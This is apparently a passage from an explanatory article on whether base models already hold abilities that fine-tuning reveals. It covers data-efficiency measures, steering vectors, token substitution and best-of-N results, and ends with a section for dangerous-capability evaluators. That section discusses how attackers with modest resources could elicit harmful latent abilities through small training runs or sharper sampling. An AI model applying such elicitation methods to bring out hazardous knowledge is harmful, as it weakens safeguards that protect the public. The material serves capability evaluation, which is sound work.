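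Suppose two base models start with a loss of 2 bits per answer, train on the same 100 examples and finish at 0.5 bits. The first improves abruptly after 10 examples, so its losses add up to 65 bits and its EDL is 15 bits. The second improves abruptly only after 80 examples, so its losses add up to 170 bits and its EDL is 120 bits. Their scores before and after training could be identical, but the first model needed far less information from the examples, as one would expect if it already had most of the ability.

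Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show how to interpret the measure:

- Random answers give an EDL of about zero, because memorising them doesn't help on new examples.
- If a task requires 50 separate pieces of knowledge and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. The information gained per example can therefore rise during training, which they associate with teaching a new ability.
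- Learning the answer format produces an early burst of improvement that can hide what happens to the ability itself. They recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

EDL also depends on the optimiser and learning rate, so models should be compared using the same training procedure. The paper is theoretical and refers to a companion paper for experiments showing that bringing out an existing ability scales differently with the amount of data than teaching a new one.

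Minimal training and best-of-N sampling can disagree in either direction. A base model might fail all 128 attempts because it never uses the required method, then learn to use it from ten examples. Another might match its fine-tuned version at N = 8 but need thousands of varied examples to solve the same problems reliably. In that case, the oracle's selection of correct answers would have supplied knowledge that training had to teach.

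### Steering the base model from inside

Each layer of a language model outputs a list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed vector to these activations can push the model towards a particular behaviour, such as checking its last result. If a few vectors can make a base model reason like its fine-tuned version, the base model's weights must already support much of that reasoning.

Venhoff and colleagues tried this on nine pairs of models. They first used each fine-tuned model's activations to sort sentences from its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to write what the fine-tuned model would write next. In the final test, the base model wrote the response. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the fine-tuned model's activations to choose a category and added the matching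 vector to the base model's activations.

The results on MATH-500 include these six pairs:

| Fine-tuned model | Training | Base | Steered base | Fine-tuned | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
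| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap on three mathematics benchmarks for models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, although its table implies about 8% unless QwQ-32B is included. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches new steps. They acknowledge that their vectors may simply be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

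The steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens for the reinforcement-learning pairs. Control experiments with ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B suggest that the content of the vectors mattered. Choosing categories at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base models perform worse than they did with no steering.

The 76% probably overstates how much reasoning the base models already had. Some of the gap seems to come from trouble with formatting or finishing answers, since the 32B base model scored slightly lower than the 7B one on grade-school problems. The larger problem is that the fine-tuned model determined when to steer and which vector to use, and selecting the next step is a large part of solving a hard problem. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can carry out many of the steps when something else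 selects them.

A simpler experiment by Zhang and colleagues has the same limitation. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write AIME solutions, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the trained model still chose roughly 250 tokens per response. Using the base model's own first choice at such positions, after the same opening word, recovered only about half of the gain.

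The trained model's usual opening word, "Alright", is better evidence of latent ability. Making the base model start with it raised the score from 10.0% to 13.2% with no other help, which is 35% of the gain from training. Other habits were harder to copy. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule at points where the trained model often paused lowered the score to 4.5%, so the benefit must depend on pausing at the right moment.

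A base model may have an internal representation of a reasoning habit without acting on it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) used a base model's activations to derive vectors associated with backtracking. Adding these vectors to the reasoning model made it backtrack, but adding them to the base model did not.

In the worked case, best-of-N left open whether the habit of checking and starting again was latent, and steering also provides evidence on this. Venhoff and colleagues found low recovery for R1-Distill-32B, which is closely related to the model in that case. This suggests that much of the habit may have been new, even though the base model could reach the same score within 16 attempts.

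### What a capability evaluator can take from a low N

A low matching N on a harmful task is a warning to anyone assessing whether a model could be dangerous that fairly little further training could bring the ability out, since reinforcement learning would have successes to reward from the start. An attacker would need suitable problems and a way to check the answers, but not a stronger model for this one to learn from. Donoway and colleagues similarly argue that people with limited resources may be able to bring out latent abilities in general with little data and computing.

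But N counts attempts per problem, not the amount of training. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME comparison, the matching N is at most 4, yet the trained model had gone through 460 training steps with 1,024 graded attempts in each, or about 470,000 attempts. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps, or about 51,000 attempts, and levelled off after about 150 steps. The whole run was still modest, using eight GPUs.

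A high N is not reassuring either, since distillation, and sometimes reinforcement learning, can produce solutions that never appeared among the base model's samples.

The sampling method can change a model's score without any training. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.9% on HumanEval with ordinary sampling, 52.4% at a temperature of 0.25 and 75.6% with their sampler. An evaluator who reported only the first figure would have given less than half the score a user could get by submitting a single answer per problem, with no answer key. Ji and colleagues warn that sharpening could bring out hazardous knowledge as effectively as it does mathematics.

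The elicitation principles from AISI and Google DeepMind described earlier support using several of these methods together, but they give no cutoff for N, so the evaluator still has to test directly how much training the ability requires. One way is to fine-tune the base model on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and report the score after each run alongside the matching N. If a small run succeeds, it puts an upper limit on the training needed to bring out the ability, but a failed run doesn't set a lower limit, because better examples or another training method might have worked.
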